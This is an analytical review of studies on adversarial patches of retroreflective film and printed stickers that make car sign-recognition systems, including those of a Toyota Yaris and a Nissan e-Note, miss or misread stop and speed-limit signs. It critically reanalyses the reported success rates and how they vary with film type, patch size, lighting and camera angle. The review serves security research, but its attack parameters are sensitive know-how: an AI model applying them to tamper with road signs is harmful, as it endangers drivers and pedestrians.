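The virtual scene contained a US stop sign or a 65 mph speed limit sign straight ahead of the car, with the sign at a height of 1.5 metres and the headlamp at 0.75 metres. The team copied the sensor size, focal length and resolution of a camera used with the open-source driving software Autoware. With those values, a 30-inch sign at 15 metres is about 120 pixels wide. The values determine the sign's size in the image but not the exposure, which affects the contrast of a saturated patch.

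The single-stage systems were two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. For the two-stage systems, the team tested a small classifier, SimpleCNN, on correctly cropped signs. They trained versions of these models on different datasets. ARTS and LISA contain American signs, GTSRB contains German signs, and Mapillary contains signs from many countries, of which the team kept only US stop and speed limit signs. One YOLOv5 model had been trained on COCO, a general dataset in which the stop sign is one of 80 object types.

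Several of these models were mediocre even without an attack. Mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, up to a maximum of 100. Faster R-CNN scored 77.0 when trained on ARTS but 21.9 on Mapillary. YOLOv5 scored 57.0 on ARTS and 37.2 on COCO, under a version of the measure that accepts looser boxes and so usually gives higher scores. SimpleCNN classified 99% of signs correctly on LISA and 98% on GTSRB, but only 81% on ARTS. The team used the ARTS versions of YOLOv5 and SimpleCNN to compare films and sizes, and later for the outdoor tests.

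A model with a low average may still have handled these two signs well. The benign failure rate on the bare rendered sign would show whether it did, but the team do not report one for the simulation. Their results with random patches are a rough substitute.

### Optimised and random patches

For the random attack, the team put a square patch of random size at a random place on the sign. They generated 100 attacks of each kind, using Type XI film and two limits on the patch's area. The table gives the attack success rates, with the patch-area ratios as column headings.

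| Sign and target model | Random, 0.1875 | Random, 0.25 | Optimised, 0.1875 | Optimised, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop: Faster R-CNN (ARTS) | 1% | 3% | 100% | 90% |
| Stop: Faster R-CNN (Mapillary) | 1% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Stop: YOLOv5 (ARTS) | 13% | 8% | 100% | 90% |
| Stop: YOLOv5 (COCO) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Stop: SimpleCNN (ARTS) | 8% | 5% | 100% | 99% |
| Stop: SimpleCNN (GTSRB) | 24% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
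| 65 mph: Faster R-CNN (ARTS) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 65 mph: Faster R-CNN (Mapillary) | 5% | 2% | 85% | 80% |
| 65 mph: SimpleCNN (ARTS) | 6% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 65 mph: SimpleCNN (LISA) | 15% | 23% | 100% | 100% |

The random-patch columns show that most of the models could read the virtual signs. Faster R-CNN still recognised the stop sign under 97 to 100% of random patches, so it was almost certainly not failing on the bare sign. The optimised patches therefore caused most of the failures in their columns, despite the low average scores. This is less certain for the GTSRB and LISA classifiers, which failed on about a fifth of the randomly patched signs.

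The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of searching for the right position. The random patches varied in size, so many were presumably smaller than the limit, while the optimised ones could be as large as the limit. Random patches of the same size as the optimised ones would have isolated the effect of position. The patches are also large. A stop sign's octagon fills 83% of the square around it, so a ratio of 0.25 allows a patch that covers 30% of the sign's face.

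On the stop sign, the attack almost never worked against the Mapillary version of Faster R-CNN, with success rates of 5% at the smaller limit and 0% at the larger, even though this detector had the lowest average score. The team suggest that it learned stop signs more robustly because it had so few classes to tell apart, but they did not test this. The same detector missed or misread the patched speed limit sign in at least 80% of cases. No patch fooled the COCO version of YOLOv5 at the smaller limit, but 68% did at the larger.

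Five of the ten rates fall when the area limit rises. This should not happen with a perfect search, because every patch that fits the smaller limit also fits the larger one. The search must sometimes have missed good patches, or returned ones that lowered the average confidence without crossing the threshold. A low rate in the table therefore doesn't rule out a better patch.

### Does the physical model earn its place?

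To test whether film colour matters, the team optimised one set of patches assuming that all film reflects white, as in the pilot, and another set using their physical model.

| Film | White, 0.1875 | White, 0.25 | Physical, 0.1875 | Physical, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-bead, Type I | 25% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Microprismatic, Type III/IV | 40% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Microprismatic, Type VIII | 35% | 65% | 50% | 90% |
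| Microprismatic, Type XI | 75% | 100% | 90% | 95% |

Tsuruoka and colleagues conclude that the physical model adds 20 to 50 points for the two lower grades, but the gain for the Type III/IV film at the larger limit was only 10 points.

The Type XI film looked almost perfectly white to the camera, so the two methods should have agreed closely, but the physical model was 15 points better at one limit and 5 points worse at the other. Differences of that size can evidently arise for reasons other than colour, such as chance in the search. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 trials each, and with 20 trials a difference of 5 points is a single trial. Only the glass-bead film, whose night colour is farthest from white, clearly stands out, with gains of 45 and 50 points.

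The comparison is also biased toward the physical model. The white assumption treats all four films alike, yet its results differ between films, so the team must have scored the patches designed under it in renderings with each film's own colour. Patches designed in those renderings naturally score better in them. To show that the physical model is closer to reality, the team would have had to build both sets of patches and photograph them on a real sign.

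The same limit applies to rendered scenes generally. They are good for comparing patches, because the lamp, camera and sign stay the same while only the patch changes, and a computer can try hundreds of candidates overnight. They can also reveal a weakness in a model. Here, they show that one plain rectangle of a colour already on the sign can be enough to fool the model once it lights up. But a success rate of 100% in Blender depends on the lamp brightness, exposure and sign material chosen for the scene. It does not measure how often cars would miss such a sign, and more renderings cannot correct an error in those inputs.

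### Film, size and number

The team next combined the four films with four patch-area ratios, from 0.0625 to 0.25, and generated 100 attacks for each combination. On the speed limit sign, attacks at every ratio succeeded every time against both YOLOv5 and SimpleCNN. The smallest ratio allows 45 square inches of patch on a 24-by-30-inch sign. The stop sign required larger patches. With Type XI film, the strongest of the four at every size, the success rate reached 100% at a ratio of 0.1875 against YOLOv5 and reached its maximum at a ratio of 0.125 against SimpleCNN.

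The team give two reasons for the difference. Speed limit signs look much alike, so a small change can turn one into another, whereas a stop sign has a unique shape and word. They also argue that a patch contrasts more with a white background, but this is less convincing because a bright patch stands out less on white than on red. They publish colour measurements only for red film, not for the black and white of a speed limit sign, so readers cannot check how the patches on it looked.

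The films may rank differently at other distances. Type VIII sheeting has a higher minimum coefficient than Type XI at an observation angle of 0.2 degrees, so a Type VIII patch could be brighter when viewed from far away, where that angle is small.

In another test on the classifier, the team divided the permitted area equally among one to five patches.

| Total patch-area ratio | 1 patch | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
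|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 70% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.125 | 95% | 90% | 65% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.1875 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They conclude that a single large patch is more effective than several small ones. But four equal patches can lie edge to edge to form the single patch, so a perfect search with four should do at least as well as with one. The fall from 95% to 40% in the second row must come at least partly from the search. Each extra patch adds numbers to choose, which makes good combinations harder to find.

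### Patches designed for another model

The digital tests most like an attack on a production car are those in which the team moved patches between models, because a real attacker also has to work with a substitute model.

Stop-sign patches made for either of the two ARTS detectors succeeded in 90% of cases against that detector and 55% against the other. Patches on the speed limit sign succeeded every time. For classifiers, the team added three standard networks. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate for the stop sign, then for the speed limit sign. The diagonal shows the rates against the model each patch was made for.

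| Designed on | SimpleCNN | ResNet50 | DenseNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | 99% / 93% | 100% / 42% | 87% / 92% | 83% / 81% |
| ResNet50 | 25% / 90% | 100% / 65% | 40% / 95% | 30% / 95% |
| DenseNet | 40% / 95% | 65% / 40% | 100% / 95% | 70% / 90% |
| EfficientNet | 55% / 55% | 70% / 40% | 65% / 60% | 100% / 60% |

When patches are tested on a model they weren't designed for, the average success rate is 61% for the stop sign and 73% for the speed limit sign. Only six of the twelve transferred rates for the speed limit sign reach 90%, although Tsuruoka and colleagues write that speed limit attacks consistently exceeded 90% across most pairs. Transfer also depends on direction. Stop-sign patches designed for SimpleCNN always fooled ResNet50, while those designed for ResNet50 fooled SimpleCNN only a quarter of the time. On the speed limit sign, 95% of the patches designed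 for ResNet50 fooled EfficientNet, compared with only 60% of those designed for EfficientNet itself, another sign that the search often stopped short of the best patch.

Results were even more erratic when the training images changed. Stop-sign patches designed on either the ARTS or the Mapillary version of Faster R-CNN never fooled the Mapillary version, but those designed on the Mapillary version fooled the ARTS version in 65% of cases. For the speed limit sign, the team report that patches designed on the Mapillary detector fooled it in 40% of cases in this test but 80 to 85% in the earlier one, and they do not explain the difference.

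Stop-sign patches designed on the ARTS version of SimpleCNN had a 94% success rate on the GTSRB version, but the success rate of patches designed on the GTSRB version fell from 100% to 0% on the ARTS version. The team attributes this drop to the possibility that ARTS may not include the wrong label towards which the GTSRB patches pushed the classifier. An attacker would not usually know which labels a manufacturer's system contains or which images it was trained on, and so could not tell in advance whether a patch designed on a substitute model would work nearly always or never.

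## Outdoor tests with a stationary camera

Photographs of real film under a real headlamp avoid the doubts about lamp brightness and sign material that affect the rendered scenes. Tsuruoka and colleagues took such photographs with a stationary camera for both of their papers. In the small 2024 pilot, they also counted failures on the bare sign at every position. For the 2025 paper, they tested many more conditions but reported bare-sign figures for only one position.

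### Twenty photographs from each position

For the pilot's physical test, the team stuck red prismatic film on the stop sign in the position chosen by the computer search. They lit the sign with the motorcycle headlamp's dipped beam and again took 20 photographs from each of five positions for YOLOv3-tiny. The table shows their percentages converted into numbers of photographs.

| Camera position | Patched sign missed | Bare sign missed | Extra misses with the patch |
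|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m, straight ahead | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10 |
| 5 m, straight ahead | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 15 |
| 7 m, straight ahead | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 1 |
| 5 m, 30 degrees to one side | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 13 |
| 5 m, 30 degrees to the other side | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7 |

At 3 metres the detector found the bare sign every time, so the patch accounts for all ten misses. At 7 metres the detector missed the patched sign 10 times and the bare sign 9 times, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few photographs, the patch's true effect at 7 metres could be anything from modestly helping the detector to causing about 35 extra misses per 100 images.

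Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that attacks succeeded less often at 7 metres partly because the detector is less reliable on distant signs. But they count every missed sign as a success, so a less reliable detector should raise the success rate. The sign gets about half as much light from the headlamp at 7 metres as at 5, but that doesn't explain the drop either, because the sign's face and the patch dim together.

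The detector missed bare signs only in photographs taken from straight ahead. Glare is one possible reason, because the smooth surface of a sign that squarely faces the lamp reflects some light straight back, as a mirror would. The team concluded that reflected headlight has little effect on the detection of a bare sign, but they report no photographs of the bare sign with the lamp off, which they would need to support this.

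The 20 photographs from each position also closely resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than 20 separate trials would. The camera set its exposure automatically, and a bright patch may have made the rest of the sign darker in the image. The dimmer lettering could explain some of the misses, and a camera with different exposure control might have given a different result. The distances are also short. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in half a second, so it could not stop in time from any of these positions.

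### A headlamp and camera on a trolley

Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues next reported success rates of at least 83% on real stop and speed limit signs. This was in a Japanese conference paper, *ヘッドライトの反射光を悪用する敵対的パッチ攻撃の提案と評価* (2024), whose English title begins *Reflection Can Be Dangerous!*

For the 2025 paper, Tsuruoka and colleagues put a headlamp and a camera on a trolley and took 100 images for each configuration. They again used YOLOv5 as the single-stage system and SimpleCNN as the classifier in the two-stage system. On the stop sign, they tested Type XI film, with a patch 50% larger for YOLOv5 than for SimpleCNN. On the 65 mph sign, they used a much smaller patch of glass-bead film against both systems.

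From 15 metres straight ahead, the attacks on both signs succeeded in every image against both systems. In the trials of the paper's polarising defence, at the same position, both systems read both bare signs correctly in every image. The patch therefore accounts for all the failures there, so this result is much clearer than the pilot's. But 100 images of one arrangement mostly show that the result was repeatable on that occasion. They give little indication of how much it would vary with another sign, piece of film or evening.

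The team then moved the trolley nearer, farther away and to the side, using the same patches, which they had designed for a camera 15 metres straight ahead. Success rates stayed high at most of these positions. The main exception was the stop sign with the two-stage system, where the attack weakened at close range. The angles already discussed may explain this, and so may the headlamp illumination, which FHWA says weakens as a driver nears a sign. The classifier also receives a more detailed image when the sign is close.

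Tsuruoka and colleagues consider this weakness unimportant because a car less than 15 metres from a stop sign should already have decided whether to stop. That is reasonable at 50 km/h, when the car covers the distance in about a second. But a car moving slowly towards a junction could still stop if it recognised the sign late.

The height of the sign mattered less. Against the single-stage system, the attacks succeeded in every image with the sign at 1.5, 1.75 and 2 metres. Against the two-stage system, the success rate on the stop sign was 76% at 1.75 metres and 78% at 2 metres, while on the speed limit sign it fell from 100% to 78%. From 15 metres away, raising the sign by half a metre changes the entrance angle by only about 2 degrees, which should hardly affect the film. The rate may have fallen because the higher sign was outside the brightest part of the beam. The team did not test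 heights above 2 metres, although signs in towns often hang higher than that so that people can walk beneath them.

They also tested whether other traffic interferes with the attack. They placed one car 15 metres from the stop sign and a second car either 7 metres behind the first or 2 metres to its side, both with headlights on. The attack on the first car's camera succeeded in every image.

This is unsurprising because, seen from the sign, a lamp 2 metres to the side is more than 7 degrees away from the camera, so nearly all the light it sends to the film returns towards the other car. When the second car is behind, the front car probably blocks much of its light. Both cars had their high beams on, but drivers normally dip theirs behind another car, which puts less light on a sign. The team conclude that the patch affects only the intended car. However, they recorded images only from that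 car, and the film would also reflect the second car's headlights back to that car's own camera.

### Moving the camera away from the lamp

In the standard set-up, the camera was at the headlamp's position. To test other positions, the team moved the camera and left the lamp in place. The observation angles in the table are based on the assumption that the camera started right beside the lamp, 15 metres from the sign.

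| Camera position | Observation angle | Stop sign, single-stage | Stop sign, two-stage | 65 mph sign, both systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the lamp | Near 0° | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 cm higher | 1.0° | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| 50 cm higher | 1.9° | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 25 cm to the left | 1.0° | 96% | 0% | 100% |

The larger observation angle probably explains why the stop-sign attack failed against the two-stage system. This is an inference, because the team did not measure how much light reached the camera. For the Type XI film, 3M specifies a minimum coefficient of retroreflection of 580 at an observation angle of 0.2 degrees, 420 at 0.5 degrees and 120 at 1.0 degree. These figures are for unprinted film. If the red film dims in the same proportion, moving the camera 25 cm from the lamp cuts the returned light it receives to about a fifth. At 50 cm it receives even less, and the patch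 may no longer be bright enough to change the classification.

Observation angle does not fully explain the results. Moving the camera 25 cm upwards or 25 cm sideways gives the same angle, but success fell to 45% in one case and to zero in the other. Prismatic film may return light unevenly around the lamp, which 3M's figures would not show because they average readings from two film orientations. The team also fooled the same kind of classifier with the camera on a car's dashboard, probably at similar angles.

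Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that two-stage systems are inherently resistant to the attack when the camera is away from its assumed position. But the attack on the speed limit sign defeated the two-stage system from every camera position. The stop-sign patch for the single-stage system was also 50% larger than the one for the two-stage system, so a fair comparison would need patches of the same size.

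The windscreen camera in the earlier example had an observation angle of 3.2 degrees at 15 metres, much larger than any angle the team tested on the trolley. The trolley's standard position therefore probably makes the stop-sign attack look stronger than it would be from a car at the same distance.

### From daylight to darkness

To measure how the attack strengthens as daylight fades, the team photographed each sign every five minutes from 16:40 until after sunset, on different clear days, and tested the images on YOLOv5. They highlight three readings for the stop sign. The last column shows the earlier worked example, a Type XI patch on a Type I stop sign 40 metres from the car, at the same light levels.

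| Surrounding light | Success on the stop sign | Patch brightness relative to sign face, worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 1,170 lux | 41.5% | 3.5 times |
| 900 lux | 85.9% | 3.9 times |
| 530 lux | 100% | 4.5 times |

The attack's success rate more than doubled as the light fell from 1,170 to 900 lux, although the calculated contrast rose by only about a tenth. Such a jump can occur when a detector's confidence is just above its detection threshold in many images, because a slightly brighter patch can then make it miss the sign in most of them.

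The speed limit attack worked in much brighter conditions, succeeding more than 90% of the time at up to 4,000 lux. The team did not report how often YOLOv5 missed the bare signs during either series. The model read all of them in the separate trial at 15 metres, so frequent failures at dusk seem unlikely, but low sun or glare could have caused some.

Tsuruoka and colleagues argue that the attack would also work in tunnels, at about 54 lux, and in overcast or rainy weather, which they put at about 100 lux. The tunnel example fits their measurements. But only a very dark overcast day is as dim as 100 lux. An ordinary one reaches 1,000 lux or more, and at that level the stop-sign attack was already losing much of its effect.

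### No test with the headlights off

At 4,000 lux, much of the light coming from the sign may be daylight, so the recogniser may misread the sign partly because of how the patch looks in daylight. A slight colour mismatch or a visible edge could be enough. Photographing the patched sign in the same daylight with the headlamp off would check for this, but neither paper reports such a test.

For the stop sign, the dusk series provides a partial substitute. The attack became reliable only as the light faded and the headlamp supplied a larger share of the patch's brightness, which suggests that the patch's daytime appearance was not enough to fool YOLOv5. Darkness alone is unlikely to explain the attack's success, because YOLOv5 recognised the bare stop sign in every image at the same distance in the defence trial.

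The evidence for the speed limit sign is mixed. When the team put polarising filters on both the lamp and the camera, which blocked most of the reflected headlamp light, YOLOv5 identified the patched sign correctly in every image. This suggests that the attack depended on the headlamp, at least in that trial. The search had also favoured patches that still let the recogniser identify the sign in simulated daylight.

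With a filter on the camera alone, however, the attack still succeeded every time. The team says this is because the patches on this sign are black and remain effective "even with minimal light". If so, dark film might help cause the failures with little contribution from the headlamp.

The headlamp's role is therefore well supported for the stop sign but uncertain for the speed limit sign in bright surroundings. The team could have settled the question by taking a few images with the lamp off at each reading.

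### One lamp, new film and clear weather

Each study used a single headlamp for its main stationary tests, but the light that reaches a sign differs from one vehicle to another. The Texas Transportation Institute measured the headlamps of 25 passenger cars and 21 light trucks and vans at typical sign positions to find out how much this light varies. Testing patches with a similar range of lamps would show whether a patch that works for one car also works for others. According to ASTM, drivers of different vehicles also encounter far more complex combinations of angles than the standard tests of sheeting include.

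The tests also leave out age and weather. The Federal Highway Administration's *Minimum Retroreflectivity Levels for Overhead Guide Signs and Street-Name Signs* (2003) plots how retroreflection changes with observation angle for both weathered and unweathered sheeting. A patch that stays on a sign for months will also weather, and its contrast will depend on whether the patch or the sign fades faster.

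FHWA describes a Caltrans review that recommended lighting signs where dew and fog are common. Such lighting would reduce the patch's contrast as daylight does, because it brightens the rest of the sign independently of the car's headlamps. On an unlit sign, fog or dew could dim the patch but also make the bare sign harder to read, so it could either help or hinder the attack. The trolley had no windscreen, so the tests did not include the effect of raindrops on one.

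A camera on a stationary trolley has time to adjust its exposure and takes sharp pictures from a fixed angle. In a moving car, vibration and motion can blur the image, and the exposure, viewing angle and apparent size of the sign change. The car also gets many chances to read the sign, and one correct frame may be enough.

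## Tests from moving cars, including two production models

Tsuruoka and colleagues also drove towards patched signs in two experiments, one with their own recognition models and one with the factory systems of two production cars.

### Drives with research models

The team mounted a camera in the centre of the dashboard of a Toyota Yaris. They drove towards a patched sign from 50 metres away at a constant 5, 15 or 25 km/h, using the same patches and the same two models as on the trolley. They sorted the video frames into 5-metre bands and stopped counting at 15 metres, the closest distance at which the whole sign was in the picture. The success rate for each band is the share of frames in which the attack worked, pooled over five drives.

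On the 65 mph sign the attack hardly ever failed. YOLOv5 got the sign wrong in every frame at every speed, and SimpleCNN's lowest failure rate in any band was 96.2%. The stop sign gave a more uneven picture:

| Model and speed | 45–50 m | 40–45 m | 35–40 m | 30–35 m | 25–30 m | 20–25 m | 15–20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, 5 km/h | 100% | 97.3% | 94.7% | 99.8% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 61.7% |
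| YOLOv5, 15 km/h | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.4% | 73.5% |
| YOLOv5, 25 km/h | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.3% | 44.5% |
| SimpleCNN, 5 km/h | 94.9% | 98.6% | 93.4% | 67.1% | 70.1% | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| SimpleCNN, 15 km/h | 94.7% | 96.4% | 98.1% | 100% | 98.3% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| SimpleCNN, 25 km/h | 89.0% | 87.2% | 93.6% | 90.2% | 95.6% | 60.8% | 28.0% |

The paper's headline success rate of at least 93.4% at 35 metres or more holds at 5 and 15 km/h. The team also write that the rate exceeded 93% at these distances regardless of speed, but SimpleCNN's results at 25 km/h include 87.2% and 89.0%. For distances under 30 metres, they report a rate of 50 to 75%, but their measurements range from 28% to 100%.

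The drop at close range fits the observation angle, which grows as the car approaches the sign. But the angles at a given distance are the same at every speed, and between 25 and 30 metres YOLOv5 failed in 64.5% of frames at 15 km/h and in all of them at 25 km/h, so geometry can't be the whole explanation. Motion blur might help the attack at higher speeds, but in the closest band the fastest drives had the lowest success rates. Much of the scatter may be variation between drives. At 25 km/h the car crosses a band in 0.7 seconds, so five drives provide less than four seconds of video for each figure.

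The trolley tests don't fit a simple explanation based on angle either. In those tests, moving the camera 25 cm sideways from the lamp completely stopped the stop-sign attack on SimpleCNN. A dashboard camera is probably farther than that from the headlamps, yet the attack still succeeded in 28 to 78% of frames in the closest band.

Tsuruoka and colleagues report no drives past the bare signs with these models, which matters most at long range. A stop sign that is 120 pixels wide in the image at 15 metres is only about 36 pixels wide at 50 metres, and the digits on a speed limit sign are much smaller. The models may have misread some bare signs at that distance, which would make the patch look more effective than it was. This is less of a concern at 15 metres, because both models read every bare sign from the trolley at that distance.

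### How early a car must read a stop sign

Tsuruoka and colleagues consider the long-range results especially worrying because 35 metres is, they say, a typical braking distance at urban speeds. A car that reads the sign only after that point may be too late to stop. Whether it is depends on its speed, the delay before it brakes and how hard it brakes:

distance = v·t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. The table uses assumed delays of 0.5 seconds for an automated car and 1.5 seconds for a human driver. Gentle braking is 3 metres per second squared, and hard braking on a dry road is 7.

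| Speed | Automated car, gentle | Automated car, hard | Human driver, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 12 m | 7 m | 14 m |
| 30 km/h | 16 m | 9 m | 17 m |
| 40 km/h | 26 m | 14 m | 25 m |
| 50 km/h | 39 m | 21 m | 35 m |
| 60 km/h | 55 m | 28 m | 45 m |

The paper's 35 metres matches the stopping distance of a human driver who brakes hard from 50 km/h. An automated car braking just as hard could stop in 21 metres, but it would normally brake gently for a stop sign and would have to start about 39 metres away. The paper's argument is sound at this speed because correct readings become common only below 30 metres, which is too late for a normal stop.

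It is weaker for the residential streets that the team mention. At 30 km/h the car needs about 16 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres from the stop sign the two models read it correctly in 22 to 72% of frames. At 25 km/h, the highest speed tested, every frame in the results was recorded while the car still had room to stop gently.

The drives also began at 50 metres, so the team have no measurements from farther away, where a car doing 60 km/h would have to read the sign. The gap between test and road speeds is larger for the 65 mph sign. At 65 mph, a car covers the stretch from 50 to 15 metres in 1.2 seconds, compared with 5 seconds in the fastest drives. It doesn't need to stop for the sign, but it gets far fewer chances to read it.

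### Printed stickers against four production cars

The number of correct frames a car needs to recognize a sign depends on software that manufacturers do not publish. Wang and colleagues studied this without access to the software in the first large comparison of physical attacks on commercial sign recognition, which they presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025.

The researchers tested four car models popular in the United States. To keep the manufacturers anonymous, they published a list of five models, one of which they had not tested. They estimated that the set-up represented at least 33.2% of the commercial traffic sign recognition systems sold there in 2023.

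The team looked for the attacks most likely to work on a system whose internals the attacker cannot inspect. They found three published methods that had hidden real signs from such models: RP2 and two newer sticker designs, SIB and FTE. They generated each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a US stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, which gave six designs per sign. They then drove past the signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) on sunny afternoons, three times for each of 30 combinations. They counted an attack as failed if the dashboard displayed the correct sign.

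The results differed sharply between cars. Some stickers had no effect, while others hid a sign in every run, making those production systems more vulnerable than the academic models in earlier studies. According to Tsuruoka and colleagues, none of the attacks on speed limit signs succeeded, so the successes must all have come from stop signs. The inventors of the FTE method had reported fooling a commercial car, but Wang and colleagues found that this success did not carry over to their wider set of vehicles.

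Three runs per combination are enough to show that an attack can work every time, but three failures are only weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. A sticker that succeeds in half of all drives would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The zero success rate for speed limit signs is more convincing because it covers several designs. If one car drove past each of the six designs three times without an error, a true average success rate above about 19% would be unlikely.

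### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the gap between academic models and cars came from the cars' memory of signs. They showed a stop sign to a car for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. The car stored the sign's type and position until it no longer needed to react, for example because it had passed the spot. The team call this spatial memorisation and found it was common in the systems they tested.

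This memory makes it much harder to hide a sign. Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its success rate per frame is 50%, but it fails in every drive because the car stores the sign in the first half. An attack that makes the car see a nonexistent sign would succeed in every drive at the same rate per frame, because the car stores the false sign after one convincing stretch.

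To turn frame results into a result for the whole approach, Wang and colleagues divide the road into stretches of length v·t, where v is the car's speed and t is the minimum time the system needs to store a sign. As in the earlier example of 20 frames, a hiding attack has to succeed in all of them, so for independent outcomes the success rates multiply:

P(sign never stored) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

The number of stretches falls as the car goes faster. If a car needed half a second to store a sign, the approach from 50 to 15 metres away would contain about 50 stretches at 5 km/h but only 5 at 50 km/h. A patch that succeeded in 90% of stretches would keep the sign hidden for the whole approach less than 1% of the time at the lower speed and 59% of the time at the higher one. Very slow test drives therefore give the car more chances to store the sign than it would have on a road. The real difference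 is probably smaller, because successive views resemble one another.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier hiding attacks in this way, the success rate fell from about 56% to about 7% for attackers with full access to the model. The recalculated rate for attacks transferred from a substitute model was about 13%. Some design improvements that raised the success rate per frame by more than 20 percentage points added only about one point over a whole approach to the sign.

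The reflective patch drives can be read in the same light. In the closest band, SimpleCNN missed or misread the stop sign in 28% of frames at 25 km/h. If each of the five drives supplied about the same number of frames, the sign can have gone completely unread in at most one of them, since two such drives would already account for 40%. The same reasoning applied to the lowest rate in each row of the results gives these limits:

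| Stop sign, speed | YOLOv5: drives in which the sign may have gone unread | SimpleCNN: drives in which the sign may have gone unread |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | At most 3 of 5 | At most 2 of 5 |
| 15 km/h | At most 2 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| 25 km/h | At most 2 of 5 | At most 1 of 5 |

A car that stored the stop sign after a single correct frame would thus have read it in at least 17 of the 30 drives, even though the attack's success rate was close to 100% at long range. A car that required several correct frames in a row might have read it less often, and some readings would have come too late to stop from a higher speed. Storing readings would not have helped with the 65 mph sign, because YOLOv5 did not read it correctly in any frame.

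### Twenty drives each in a Yaris and an e-Note

To test production systems, Tsuruoka and colleagues used a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note. The target was a Japanese 30 km/h sign, which both cars could read, as could a YOLOv5 model that the team had trained on German signs. They approached the sign from 50 metres at 5 km/h, 20 times in each car with the patch and 20 times without. The cars showed a result only after passing the sign, so each drive produced one success or failure, and the team could not tell from what distance the car had read the sign.

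| | Yaris | e-Note |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the bare sign | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Failures on the patched sign | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| 95% confidence interval for the patched sign | 36% to 81% | 51% to 91% |
| Increase with the patch | 55 points | 65 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the increase | 27 to 74 points | 35 to 81 points |

The intervals show which true rates are reasonably compatible with so few drives. Those for the failure rates use the Clopper–Pearson method, and those for the increases use Newcombe's method. Even the low ends of the intervals for the increases are large. If the patch had no effect, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments for either car.

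The size of the effect is much less certain. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of at least 60% against commercial systems, but the 60% comes from 20 drives with one car, and the true rate could be well below half. The correction for benign failures described earlier gives 11 in 19 (58%) for the Yaris and 13 in 18 (72%) for the e-Note. The difference between the two cars could easily be due to chance.

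These calculations treat the drives as independent, but all the drives used the same sign, the same two cars and probably very similar conditions. The intervals therefore describe a repeat of this experiment better than they describe other roads. The team report no drives past the patched sign with the headlights off, so the results show that the patch disrupts the two systems but not how much of the disruption comes from reflected headlight.

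In the team's illustrated examples, the Yaris kept displaying the previous limit of 50 km/h, while the e-Note displayed 60 km/h. Keeping the old limit on the Yaris's display is difficult, because a single correct reading during the 36-second approach could have updated it. If the Yaris read the sign 20 times independently, the patch would have had to succeed in 97.5% of those readings to hide the sign in 60% of drives. More likely, conditions varied between drives, and the patch worked throughout some approaches but failed in others.

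The e-Note's memory may have helped the attack. If the car stores a false 60 as readily as a true 30, one misreading is enough for the attack to succeed, unless a later reading corrects it. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows which reading takes priority. The team counted displays of a false limit together with failures to display a new one, so their figures do not show how often each occurred.

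### Why film might work where stickers failed

Tsuruoka and colleagues contrast their rates of 60% and 75% with the 0% that printed stickers achieved on speed limit signs. They say rates were lower on production cars than on research models because of memory, which they describe as lasting a very short time. But the study they cite for this found that a car still had a sign in memory after a minute.

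They say the film does better because it sends light back to the car at any angle, so it keeps working throughout the approach and never gives the car a clear view of the sign to store. The research-model drives support this for the 65 mph sign, where the attack worked at every distance, but not for the stop sign. A printed sticker is also present throughout the approach, so persistence alone cannot explain why the film worked and the sticker did not.

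Brightness is a more plausible reason, because film under headlights can saturate the camera's pixels, while a sticker in daylight cannot be brighter than white paint. Finding an effective patch would also have been easier than designing a sticker if systems read dimly lit signs with less confidence to begin with. Both explanations concern night driving, which the sticker tests did not include.

| | Printed stickers | Reflective film |
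|---|---|---|
| Study | Wang and colleagues | Tsuruoka and colleagues |
| Cars | Four anonymous US models | 2024 Yaris and e-Note |
| Speed limit sign | US, 25 mph | Japanese, 30 km/h |
| Light | Sun, 25,000 to 30,000 lux | Car headlights; surrounding light not stated |
| Speed | 8 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Drives | 3 per combination | 20 per car |
| Success | 0% | 60% and 75% |

The two columns differ in almost everything. The difference in cars may matter most, because the sticker study found attacks that worked every time on one system and never on another. The Yaris and the e-Note might be vulnerable to stickers too. A US speed limit sign is a rectangle with words and a number, whereas the Japanese sign is round with a red border, so the recognisers had to tell apart different sets of similar signs. The speeds are close, but the slower drives gave the Yaris and the e-Note about 60% more time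 to read the sign, which would make a hiding attack harder.

A fair comparison would test film and a printed sticker on the same sign, with the same car, on the same night. The team could have done this, since Takami Sato and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both studies and the group had already reproduced RP2 stickers on a stop sign for another part of the 2025 paper.

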